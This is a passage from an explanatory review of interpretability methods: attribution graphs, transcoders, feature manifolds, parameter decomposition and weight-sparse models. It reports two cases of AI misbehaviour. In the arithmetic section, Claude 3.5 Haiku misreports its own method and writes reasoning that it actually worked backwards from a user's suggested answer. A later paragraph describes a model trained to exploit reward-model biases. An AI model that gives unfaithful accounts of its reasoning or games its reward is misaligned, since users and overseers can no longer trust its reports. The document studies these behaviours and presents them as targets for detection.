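The circuits described so far mostly consist of heads and MLP layers. These parts come without labels, and each usually does several unrelated jobs. An attribution graph maps how features influence one another and the output on one prompt. Because its parts are learned features, a person can label many of them and follow the graph as a series of steps.

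Anthropic published its method for making attribution graphs in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024.

### Replacing the MLP layers

SAE latents are hard to build circuits from. An SAE reconstructs the activations at one place in the network, so an MLP layer full of polysemantic neurons still lies between one SAE and the next. One latent's effect on another through that layer depends on everything else that is active.

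A transcoder avoids this by replacing the layer with a sparse network trained to predict the layer's output from its input. Like an SAE latent, each transcoder feature has an encoder vector and a decoder vector. The direct connection from one feature to a later one is the dot product of the first feature's decoder vector and the later feature's encoder vector, and it is the same for every prompt.

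Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

a(k) = JumpReLU(W_e(k) x(k))

y'(ℓ) = W_d(1→ℓ) a(1) + W_d(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + W_d(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

Here x(k) is the residual stream at layer k, a(k) lists the activations of that layer's features, and y'(ℓ) is the copy of the MLP output at layer ℓ. Training reduces the squared error of the copies, summed over all layers, plus a penalty for active features.

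Cross-layer transcoders make graphs shorter. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders produced a seven-step chain consisting entirely of Copenhagen features. In many models the residual stream grows from layer to layer, so the model has to keep amplifying information to stop later additions from outweighing it. The cross-layer transcoder replaced the chain with features in layer 1.

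The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which an average of 235 were active per token, and a reconstruction error of 21.7%. With 10 million features, the transcoder for an 18-layer research model reached an error of 11.5%. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a transcoder takes about 210 hours on an H100 graphics processor for Gemma 2 2B and about 3,800 hours for the 9B version.

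Replacing every MLP layer with the transcoder gives a replacement model. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, which excluded easy tokens, where agreement would probably be higher. Even so, this replacement is too inaccurate to explain the original by itself.

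### Building the graph for one prompt

Reconstruction errors compound across layers, so researchers correct them separately for each prompt. They run the original model and store its attention patterns and the denominators it uses to rescale the residual stream. They then use these stored values in the replacement model and add an error term to each MLP output, equal to the difference between the original layer's output and the transcoder's. The result, called a local replacement model, gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. Because the error terms guarantee this match, it is not evidence that the explanation is correct.

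With attention fixed, the only non-linear step left is each feature's own threshold. One feature's contribution to another is therefore a simple product:

contribution = activation of the source × connection weight

Suppose a "Texas" feature has an activation of 2.0 and connects to a "say Austin" feature with a weight of 0.3, so it contributes 0.6 to that feature's input. If a "say a capital" feature contributes 0.5 and an error term contributes −0.1, the total is 1.0. This exceeds the "say Austin" feature's threshold of 0.7, so the feature is active at 1.0. Without "Texas", the total would be 0.4 and the feature would be off.

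The weight of 0.3 is the sum of the effects along all routes between the two features, directly through the residual stream or through attention heads. The effects through heads depend on where the heads attend, so the weight can differ on another prompt.

The nodes of the graph are the active features, the prompt's tokens, the error terms and the possible outputs. Even a short prompt's graph can have millions of edges, so an algorithm then prunes it. The algorithm scores each node by its influence on the output along all paths. If one node supplies 60% of a second node's input, and the second supplies 50% of the output's input, this path adds 0.3 to the first node's score. By default, the algorithm keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the total influence, which typically removes nine nodes in ten.

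A person then groups the remaining features that play the same role into supernodes. In one example from *Circuit Tracing*, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three features respond to "digital" in different spellings and contexts, but only the word's first letter matters here. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping and found no method that covered all their cases.

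The last step is to test the graph in the original model. Researchers usually clamp a group of features to a negative multiple of its original activation and observe how the other features and the output change. The direct effect of one feature on the next is nearly certain to appear, because the graph's edges come from the model's own weights and the experiment, like the graph, keeps attention fixed. The graph's predictions about later steps, and especially about the output, could still fail.

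### Dallas, Texas and Austin

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could do this by working out the state first or by using a memorised link between Dallas and Austin. The graph suggests that it does both. "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which promote "say Austin". Features for the word "capital" promote "say a capital", which also promotes "say Austin". The "Dallas" features also have direct positive connections to "Austin".

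Inhibiting the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but left the "say a capital" features largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting the "capital" features weakened the "say a capital" features and left the "Texas" features largely unchanged.

The best evidence for the middle step is a swap experiment. Lindsey and colleagues made a second graph for the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas", and took the "California" features from it. When they inhibited the "Texas" features in the original prompt and activated the "California" ones, the model answered "Sacramento". The way the graph was built did not guarantee this result. Similar swaps worked for places other than American states, though some needed a stronger intervention.

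This explains one answer. The *MicroLens* results suggest that a model may skip the middle step for other cities.

### Planning a rhyme

The best-known case study is about how Haiku writes a couplet. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," it continues with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues expected Haiku to write the second line one word at a time and choose a rhyming word only when it reached the end.

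They found instead that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Features for the sound at the end of "grab it" had activated these rhyme words' features. The "rabbit" features also influenced words in the middle of the line. In the graph for "like", for example, they promoted features for comparisons, which lead naturally to "like a starving rabbit".

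Suppressing the "rabbit" features made the model write a different line that suited "habit". In another experiment, the researchers suppressed both words and activated a "green" feature from a different poem, trying one token at a time. The last word changed only when they intervened at the line break. They then added "rabbit" or "green" in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended its line with the chosen word 70% of the time. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light," it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green." "Green" doesn't rhyme with "light", so the added word apparently overrode the rhyme scheme.

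*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes a later study of rhyming by Michael Hanna and Emmanuel Ameisen. Under their definition, this is planning only if the features predict the word before the model writes it and affect whether the model writes it. The carrot poem meets both requirements. The natural language autoencoders described earlier also found a representation of a rabbit at the end of the same first line in the much newer Claude Opus 4.6. However, Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The transcoder may lack the right features for the others, or the model may not always plan.

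### Arithmetic and written reasoning

Haiku's graph for "36+59=" splits into parallel paths. One estimates the answer at roughly 92. Another works out the last digit with a feature that responds to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, and promotes answers ending in 5. Together they give 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98, as if it had kept the tens digit and added 9 to 9. But suppressing the features for the 9 gave 91 rather than the 92 expected from adding 6 to 6, so Ameisen and colleagues advise against reading too much into the exact numbers.

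When asked how it got 95, Haiku described the method taught in school, including carrying the 1, but the graph contains no sign that it used that method. A model learns to explain arithmetic from explanations people have written, and it separately learns to do arithmetic.

The written steps in a model's reasoning can be misleading too. In one test, Haiku had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and the user claimed to have got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, but the graph showed that it got 0.8 by dividing the user's 4 by 5. Changing the suggested answer consistently made the model's reasoning end at the new one. On an easy problem, the square root of 64, a wrong suggestion didn't change the result.

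Lindsey and colleagues also studied a model that other researchers had trained to exploit known biases in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. One bias favours poems that end with an extra verse about the poem itself. Features for these biases were active in ordinary conversations. Inhibiting them lowered the model's probability of starting such a verse from about 48% to 12%. Lindsey and colleagues already knew what the model had been trained to do, so this wasn't a realistic audit.

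### How often the method works

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even these cases cover only a small part of what the model does.

One reason attribution graphs fail is that they show what information attention heads move but not why the heads attend where they do. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the output but leaves out how an induction head found it, which researchers had explained years earlier with simpler methods. Similarly, when the answer to a multiple-choice question is B, the graph shows the model copying that letter from the correct option but not how it identified the option as correct.

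Error terms also limit the graphs, because nothing in the graph explains them. The replacement score measures how much of the influence on the output traces back to the prompt's tokens instead of error terms. On the 18-layer model, the graph for "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone", scored 0.61, so 39% of the influence was unexplained. With one transcoder per layer, the score was 0.37. When Haiku refused a request for malware with scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, and the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal.

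A standard graph shows only active features, so it can also miss cases where a feature's inactivity matters. Haiku, for example, has "can't answer" features that are on by default and that features for familiar names switch off. When the model wrongly answers a question about an unfamiliar person, the graph doesn't show that the "can't answer" features were off. Lindsey and colleagues worked around this by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin".

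Finally, the replacement model may compute the same values as the original through a different mechanism. To check this, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a fairly good rank correlation (0.72) with the measured effect. They also made the same changes to the original model and the local replacement. One layer later, the two models' responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers, so long chains in a graph are less trustworthy than short ones.

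The cross-layer design may add to this problem. Suppose a feature in layer 1 activates one in layer 2, which writes to the output. A cross-layer transcoder can produce the same values with one active feature instead of two, by having the first feature write everything. The sparsity penalty favours this, although the original model takes two steps. In the Copenhagen example, the per-layer graph contains Copenhagen and Denmark features that reinforce each other, but the cross-layer graph doesn't show this. The shorter graph is easier to read but doesn't necessarily match the model more closely. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) cites a critique on the forum LessWrong called "Cross-layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful circuits".

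### Open tools and replications

Haiku's weights are not public, so outsiders can't repeat the experiments on it. *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (Anthropic, May 2025) announced circuit-tracer, a free library for open models. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski built it as Anthropic fellows, and Decode Research added it to Neuronpedia, where anyone can make a graph without writing code. The library first supported Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. *CLT-Forge* (2026) describes a separate library for training cross-layer transcoders.

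Researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind then compared their results. In *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape*, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) report that Gemma 2 2B also activates "Texas" features and then "say Austin" features on a version of the Dallas prompt, again alongside a shortcut. By then, users had made more than 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia. This is good evidence that the method works outside Anthropic, which invented it, though Anthropic's researchers took part and the models were small and had less interesting behaviour than Haiku.

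Goodfire tested the method on a task with a known answer, completing prompts about a war's final year, which had also been used to test ACDC. In GPT-2, it found features that promote suitable years only when the starting year ends in a number close to 11, and others that promote large numbers regardless of the starting year. Another feature promotes even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help with the task. In *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, Goodfire interprets these results as support for the method, but also as a hint that sparse replacements divide up a mechanism differently from earlier analyses.

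Addition raises the same doubt. Other researchers have evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometry, much like the small network that adds modulo 113. Attribution graphs for addition, however, show lookup features for particular combinations of digits. *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape* suggests that transcoders "shatter" such geometric structures, because training rewards them for preserving information but not its geometry. If so, the lookup features could be accurate for each sum and still hide the general rule. Each graph records one calculation, so finding the rule means comparing many graphs.

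The joint work also tested whether a replacement model that imitates the original more closely gives better graphs. Training GPT-2's transcoders further brought the replacement's predictions closer to the original's, with divergence falling from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705. Cross-layer transcoders generally did better than per-layer ones with a similar number of parameters, but the difference wasn't dramatic.

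### Extensions

The most obvious gap in earlier attribution graphs was that they did not explain attention patterns. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains these patterns by pairs of features, one at the position a head attends from and one at the position it attends to, and adds this information to the graph. Neuronpedia has since added graphs that include attention, made with tools from the OpenMOSS group.

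*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead changes the model, training GPT-2 further to make its attention sparse. Explaining 90% of the influence that an edge carries through attention then took 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions. The simpler explanation applies to the retrained model, though, and the original may work differently.

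A standard graph explains a single token, but newer models often write long chains of reasoning before they answer. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) traces selected tokens in each sentence of the reasoning and combines the results into one graph per sentence. It aims to detect reasoning that doesn't match what the model computed, as in the cosine example, without studying each case by hand.

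Other work applies the method to models that process or generate images. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) trains transcoders for Gemma-3-4B-it, which accepts images as well as text, and still relies on human experts to extract the final circuit. *DifFRACT* (2026) adapts the method to FLUX.1, which generates images over several steps, by using transcoders that take the current step into account. Its graphs also hold attention fixed.

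*ADAG* (2026) traces the model's own MLP neurons instead of transcoder features, then groups them and describes the groups automatically. This avoids training a transcoder and leaves no reconstruction error, but many of the neurons are polysemantic. In tests on the 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues found that neurons did substantially worse than either kind of transcoder, even after weak activations were removed.

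A graph can also end at a linear probe's score instead of a word. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traces the features that contribute to such a score. For a probe meant to detect harmful requests, this kind of graph could help show whether the score depends on the harmful content or on something accidental, such as the question marks in the harmless examples.

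## What are the right parts to divide a network into?

Researchers can describe the same transformer in several ways. The circuit for the sentences about Mary and John consists of attention heads. An attribution graph for one of those sentences would consist of transcoder features, and distributed alignment search would return a few directions. Each description can predict some of the model's behaviour, but they divide the model into different parts, and there is no accepted theory of which parts the network itself uses.

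*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) calls how to divide a network a central problem and lists a defect for each obvious candidate. Neurons and attention heads are often polysemantic. Single layers are too coarse, and some representations seem to spread over several of them. SAE latents depend on their training data, and nobody has a satisfactory formal definition of the features they are supposed to match. Latents also describe only activations, while the computation happens in the weights and the non-linear functions.

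Editing weights to change one behaviour, or predicting how a mechanism will act on unfamiliar text, requires dividing the network into parts that correspond to what it actually computes with.

### Weekdays on a circle

In the simplest form of the linear representation hypothesis, each feature corresponds to one direction. The days of the week fit this badly because they form a cycle. A model could represent them as the numbers 0 to 6 along a single direction, but Sunday would then be as far as possible from Monday. If each day had its own unrelated direction, their order would be lost.

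Joshua Engels and others used SAEs to search for features that need more than one dimension. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), they report that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week and the months of the year as points on circles. If the days are evenly spaced, neighbouring days are 360/7 = 51.4 degrees apart, so moving two days later means turning 103 degrees from any starting day. The small network that adds modulo 113 also adds by rotation. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B used their circles for sums with days and months.

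Engels and his co-authors also concluded that the circles represent time continuously, so that a point between Monday and Tuesday would mean something like late Monday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) dispute this in *Spokes, not a Ring*. They drew a smooth curve through the average activations for the seven days in Llama 3.1 8B and moved an activation along it in equal steps at layer 2. The model's output hardly changed near each day but changed quickly between days.

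They then looked for inputs whose activations would fall in the gaps between days. Adding a clock time, as in "It was {time} on {day}", moved the activation around the ring by at most 6.3 degrees, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far. Steering along the ring had almost no effect on the hour the model predicted for a train's departure, but steering in a direction off the ring shifted it by one to two hours. In ordinary web text, the activations clustered around the seven days.

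Steering at layer 28 gave smoother changes. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, also report smooth changes between Wednesday and Thursday in the same model. Gupta and colleagues expect late layers to represent the coming output more than the day itself, and output probabilities can shift gradually even between two distinct words. If Gupta and colleagues are right, seven latents, one per day, would describe the weekdays fairly well, though they would leave out the calendar order.

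### Counting the characters in a line

The evidence for a continuous curve is stronger when the quantity takes many values. Emails, source code and court rulings often have lines of limited width, and language models learn to predict where the lines break. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published online in October 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. In one prompt, lines have at most 50 characters and the text has reached character 42. If the next word is "tin", which would end at character 46, the model writes it on the same line, but if it is "aluminum", which would end at 51, the model starts a new line. The model receives only tokens, so it has to learn how many characters each one contains.

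Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each character count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages formed a twisting curve, which they call a manifold. Each position along the curve stands for a count. Capturing 95% of the curve's variation took six dimensions, so a single direction does not fully describe the representation, even though a linear probe explained 98.5% of the variation in the count. A curve through a few dimensions is a compromise between giving each count its own dimension, which would be wasteful, and putting all the counts on a straight line, which would make nearby counts hard to tell apart.

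The curve affects the model's behaviour. Within those six dimensions, replacing the average activation for the true count with the average for another count changed where the model broke the line. Removing the dimensions greatly changed the model's predictions only when the next token was a line break.

The geometry also explains how the model estimates the remaining space. The line width and the current count lie on two similar curves. An attention head rotates one curve to line up with the other at a fixed offset, which makes the dot product large when the difference between the width and the count falls in a certain range. Together, several heads with different offsets give a precise estimate.

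An attribution graph describes the same process using ten features for the current count, each covering a range such as 35–55 or 45–65. This description is also accurate, but it has many more pieces and interactions, which Gurnee and colleagues call a "complexity tax". The features still helped them find the curve. They had first tried probing and patching without the graph, but made little progress because they were probing for quantities that the model didn't represent cleanly. The geometric description is easiest to find when researchers already know which quantity varies.

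### A circle in a dictionary of directions

An SAE can only add up single directions, so it has to represent a circle in pieces. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained small SAEs on points from a circle. In SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 latents, the latents tiled the circle, each covering one arc.

A plane has only two dimensions, but adding more latents keeps lowering the sparsity penalty. Suppose the latents' directions have length 1 and are evenly spaced, and a point on the circle lies midway between two neighbours, at an angle a from each. To reconstruct the point exactly, each of the two latents needs a strength of 1/(2 cos a), so the penalty is λ/cos a.

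| Latents | Angle between neighbours | Penalty for a point midway between them |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90° | 1.414λ |
| 8 | 45° | 1.082λ |
| 24 | 15° | 1.009λ |

A point that lies exactly on a latent's direction has a loss of λ, and points between directions have a higher loss, so tiling a curve more finely always lowers the loss a little. This can leave too few latents for rare features if an SAE uses many of them on a common curve. In one simulation by Michaud and colleagues, a single common curved feature took up most of the dictionary, and an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features. They don't know whether real SAEs behave like this. When their artificial points also varied in distance from the centre, extra latents stopped helping early on.

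Bhalla and colleagues trained SAEs on Llama 3.1 8B and found that many overlapping, partly redundant latents covered the curve. This falls between two ideal cases, one where a small fixed group of latents spans the whole curve and one where each latent covers its own stretch. Among the latents for years, some responded to the last digit, so they became active once every ten years, while others carried information about the decade. Together the latents held all the information, but no single latent showed that years form a sequence.

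Bhalla and colleagues suggest this explains some known faults of SAEs. A curve can be tiled in many equally good ways, so SAEs with different random starting weights could learn different latents for the same curve. Clamping one latent could also push an activation off the curve, which might explain why steering with single latents often works poorly. These explanations are plausible, but the paper doesn't test how much of each fault they account for.

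One remedy is to group latents after training by which ones tend to be active together or exclude each other. This recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and an unexpected one for measurement uncertainty in scientific text. Bhalla and colleagues call this method a workaround, because latents with mixed roles make the groups less distinct.

### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition divides the weights instead of the activations. Dan Braun and others introduced one such method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025). It writes a network's weights as a sum of components with three aims:

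- **Faithfulness**: the components add up to the original weights. This is a narrower meaning than in circuit analysis.
- **Minimality**: reproducing the network's behaviour takes as few components as possible.
- **Simplicity**: each component involves as little computation as possible.

A tiny example shows why all three are necessary. Take a layer that copies a vector of two numbers unchanged, and suppose that one of the two numbers is always zero. There are many ways to split its weight matrix, W, including these:

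| Components | Do they add up to W? | Components needed per input | Numbers each component can copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for each number | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| One along (1, 1), one along (1, −1) | Yes | 2 | Neither alone |
| W itself | Yes | 1 | 2 |

All three options satisfy faithfulness. Minimality rules out the diagonal split, because the input (1, 0) is the sum of (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5) and so uses both diagonal components. Simplicity rules out keeping W whole. The best split depends on the inputs as well as the weights. If the two input numbers were always equal, the component along (1, 1) would be enough.

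Braun's method estimates how much each component contributes to the output and trains the components so that few contribute at a time. Each component is a full set of weights for the network, so storing a hundred of them takes a hundred times the network's memory.

Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), which Lucius Bushnaq, Braun and Lee Sharkey published later in 2025, is cheaper. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, explain its main ideas and extend them. SPD splits each weight matrix into simple pieces called subcomponents:

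W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each subcomponent reads how strongly the input points along v and writes that amount along u. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, so the method can handle superposition. For every token, a separate small network predicts how necessary each subcomponent is, as a number g between 0 and 1. Training then multiplies each subcomponent by a random number between g and 1 and checks that the output stays the same. A subcomponent with g = 1 must therefore stay whole, while one with g = 0 should be removable in any proportion. Other researchers had applied SPD to a toy model of induction and to a single layer of GPT-2 small.

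Random removal can miss parts that cancel. Suppose one subcomponent adds 5 to a logit and another subtracts 5. Removing either one alone changes the logit, but removing both does not. If there are many such pairs, the errors from random removal tend to average out. The successor, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), therefore also searches for the most damaging combination of removals and trains against it. It also penalizes subcomponents that are necessary on many tokens, since some seemed to combine two unrelated functions.

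Bushnaq and colleagues used VPD on a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They split all 24 weight matrices in its attention and MLP layers into 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 10,000 remained in use. Processing a token required an average of 205 subcomponents. Many had recognisable roles, and those in attention layers typically spanned several heads, which suggests that the head was the wrong unit for those computations. As a proof of concept, the researchers also edited the weights by hand to change how the model predicts emotions.

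The decomposition is far from exact. Keeping only the subcomponents the method marked as necessary raised the model's loss from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, about the loss the original had reached after 8–12% of its training. Longer searches for damaging removals also found much worse ones, with the output's divergence from the original rising from 0.83 after 20 search steps to 25 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness wouldn't be desirable, but they don't claim to have reached the right level of robustness.

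At a given sparsity, VPD reproduced the model's predictions better than transcoders with their standard training. The comparison was uneven because VPD trains on the final output, while standard transcoders train on each layer's activations. When both methods had the same training goal, VPD no longer had a clear advantage, although it still performed better on tests that differed from that goal.

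Scaling up has been difficult. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) tried VPD on one matrix in each of three pretrained models. A language model then had to pick out the one text in five that didn't activate a given component, a task where guessing scores 0.20. VPD components scored 0.37 in GPT-2 small, but only 0.20 in Gemma 2 2B and 0.22 in Qwen-3-8B.

Cao and colleagues' own method ties each weight component to a feature in the activations, so that the component is on exactly when the feature is active. It also trains the components to reproduce the matrix's output instead of the model's final output. It scored 0.62 on Gemma and 0.57 on Qwen. A transcoder that they reinterpreted as a set of weight components did about as well on Qwen, at 0.60, but reached only 0.29 on Gemma. They were comparing their method with one they were trying to improve on, so an independent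 test would help.

They decomposed the whole stack of layers only for GPT-2 small, which gave 442,368 components. Some of these matched parts of the circuit for Mary and John. Deleting one pair of components from the weights of an S-inhibition head largely suppressed the attention pattern that gives the head its role. This is more precise than ablating the whole head, because it leaves the rest of the head's weights in place. But some components were too broad. One detected the token after any name, whereas the circuit needs to detect the token after "John".

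### Training a network that is easier to read

A third approach is to train a new network with so few connections that people can follow them. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, did this at OpenAI with models trained on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero, keeping fewer as training went on. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron could then read from and write to only a few places, which makes the model less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

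For each of 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right kind of quotation mark to close a string, an algorithm searched the models for the smallest circuit that could still do the task, holding everything else at its average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary dense models with the same loss on the training data.

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron in the first MLP layer detects any quotation mark. A second neuron is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the end.

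Another circuit counts how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the whole text so far. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. The full network did make this mistake, as did dense models of similar ability. Correctly predicting a failure that nobody had designed into the test is better evidence for the explanation than a small circuit alone.

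*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) studied single weights and found that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in weight-sparse transformers have explanations that pass its checks. This was not true of dense models.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. At a fixed model size, making the weights sparser makes the circuits smaller but the model worse. Wider models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues could not keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a more recent review, still lists this as a challenge.

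Gao and colleagues don't expect to build a frontier model this way, so they also tried to use a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained the two with "bridges", which translate activations between them before every attention and MLP layer. The sparse model was trained so that runs that switched from one network to the other still gave the dense model's output. When they changed the sparse model's signal for quote type and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A similar edit, meant to make it end a line of code with a colon, had a weaker effect. These results cover two hand-picked signals in a four-layer model, so they show that translation is possible but not that the two networks generally work alike.

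### Reach and assumptions

The approaches differ most in how far they have scaled and in what has to be true for them to work.

| Approach | What it assumes | Largest model so far |
|---|---|---|
| Split activations | The important variables appear in the activations as sparse directions or simple curves | Commercial models such as Claude 3.5 Haiku, with much left unexplained |
| Split weights | Each input uses only a few simple parts of the weights | GPT-2 small for all layers, Qwen-3-8B for one matrix |
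| Train sparse weights | What researchers learn from a sparse model carries over to dense ones | Tens of millions of non-zero weights |

Of these approaches, only splitting activations has produced results on models as large as current commercial ones. Its weakness is that researchers may find good features and still learn little about how the weights compute them. Splitting weights addresses this problem directly, but the evidence that it works on a whole model comes from small models. Sparse training has produced the most complete explanations, but the network explained has no other practical use.

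The boundaries between these methods are also becoming less clear. Cao and colleagues show that a transcoder is a special case of their weight decomposition, and the bridges in the OpenAI work resemble SAEs whose latents are the activations of another model. All of these methods are used to look for a small number of parts that matter at any one time. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that cannot be described simply, in which case no choice of parts would make those models easy to understand.

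## How can one tell whether an explanation is correct?

An explanation of a network can be correct in several senses. It is plausible if a reader finds it convincing, and predictive if it lets someone work out what the network will do on new inputs. It is causally faithful if changing the parts it names has the effects it implies, and unique if no conflicting explanation passes the same tests.

An explanation can meet one of these standards without meeting another. Claude 3.5 Haiku's description of how it had added 36 and 59 was plausible, but the attribution graph contained no sign of that method. A probe can predict a property on thousands of new texts even if the network never uses the direction the probe found.

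*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses a tiny network to show how the other standards can lead to different conclusions. The network's input, X, is 0 or 1. Two parts, A and B, each copy X. The output is 1 if at least one of them is 1, so it always equals X.

Suppose a researcher concludes that A carries the input to the output and B is irrelevant. This account correctly predicts the output for every input, and it passes the usual test of a circuit because the network still works with B set to 0. But the opposite account, that only B matters, passes both tests too. Both accounts make wrong predictions when an experimenter changes the component they treat as essential. If X is 1 and the experimenter sets A to 0, the first account implies an output of 0, but the network still gives 1.

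| Account | Predicts the output for every X | Works with all other parts set to zero | Predicts the effect of changing A or B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only A matters | Yes | Yes | No |
| Only B matters | Yes | Yes | No |
| Either is enough | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Preferring the smallest circuit makes things worse here because it rules out the only account that passes every test. Changing A and B one at a time shows which account is right. More tests of this kind can only reduce the number of remaining accounts, but in a large network nobody knows in advance which changes will distinguish them.

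### Thousands of explanations for one small network

In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if the data can single out one value for it. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) examines whether the field's usual tests make explanations identifiable in the same sense. It uses networks small enough to check every possible circuit.

Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are many ways to build XOR from simpler logical steps, including these two:

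(x OR y) AND NOT (x AND y)
(x AND NOT y) OR (y AND NOT x)

Méloux and colleagues first worked from the network to the algorithm. They tried every combination of neurons and connections, and found 85 circuits that gave the right answer on all the test data. For each circuit, they looked for logical steps that matched the activations of its neurons. An average of about 536 sets of steps fitted each circuit, making 45,543 explanations in total.

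They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and searching the network for neurons that could hold the intermediate values. They tested each candidate with interchange interventions, the swaps used in causal abstraction. Both algorithms passed with perfect scores, and there were 159 ways to map them onto the network.

The disagreement is probably smaller than the large totals suggest, because two circuits that differ by one harmless connection count as separate circuits. It is more worrying that two different algorithms both passed a causal test perfectly.

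Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. Starting from circuits, the search never found exactly one explanation for a network. Starting from algorithms, it did so for fewer than 2% of networks. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

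Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number of explanations, though the effect levelled off after about four functions. A network trained on more tasks may have less spare capacity for alternative explanations. Language models learn many tasks, so the problem might be milder for them, but Méloux and colleagues note that this remains to be shown.

They also discuss whether a network needs a single explanation. Classical mechanics has Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations, which describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions, and physicists use both. On a pragmatic view, an explanation of a network only has to help people predict and control its behavior.

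This defence works if the competing accounts make the same predictions about everything their user intends to do. The two versions of mechanics always make the same predictions, but two accounts of a network may agree on the tested inputs and differ elsewhere. Someone who wants to disable a behaviour by removing A needs to know whether B would keep it going, as backup heads do in self-repair. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore recommends reporting all the accounts that pass the tests instead of picking one.

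### Fitting an algorithm to an untrained model

Causal abstraction seems to offer a stricter test, because the network has to respond to swaps in the same way as the algorithm. How strict it is depends on where the experimenter may look for the algorithm's variables. Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks only for straight directions. It rotates the activation, swaps some of the resulting numbers with those from another prompt, and rotates back. The general form is

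h' = φ⁻¹(s)

where s is φ(h) with some entries replaced by those of φ(h_other). The alignment map φ can be any reversible function, and nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires it to be a rotation.

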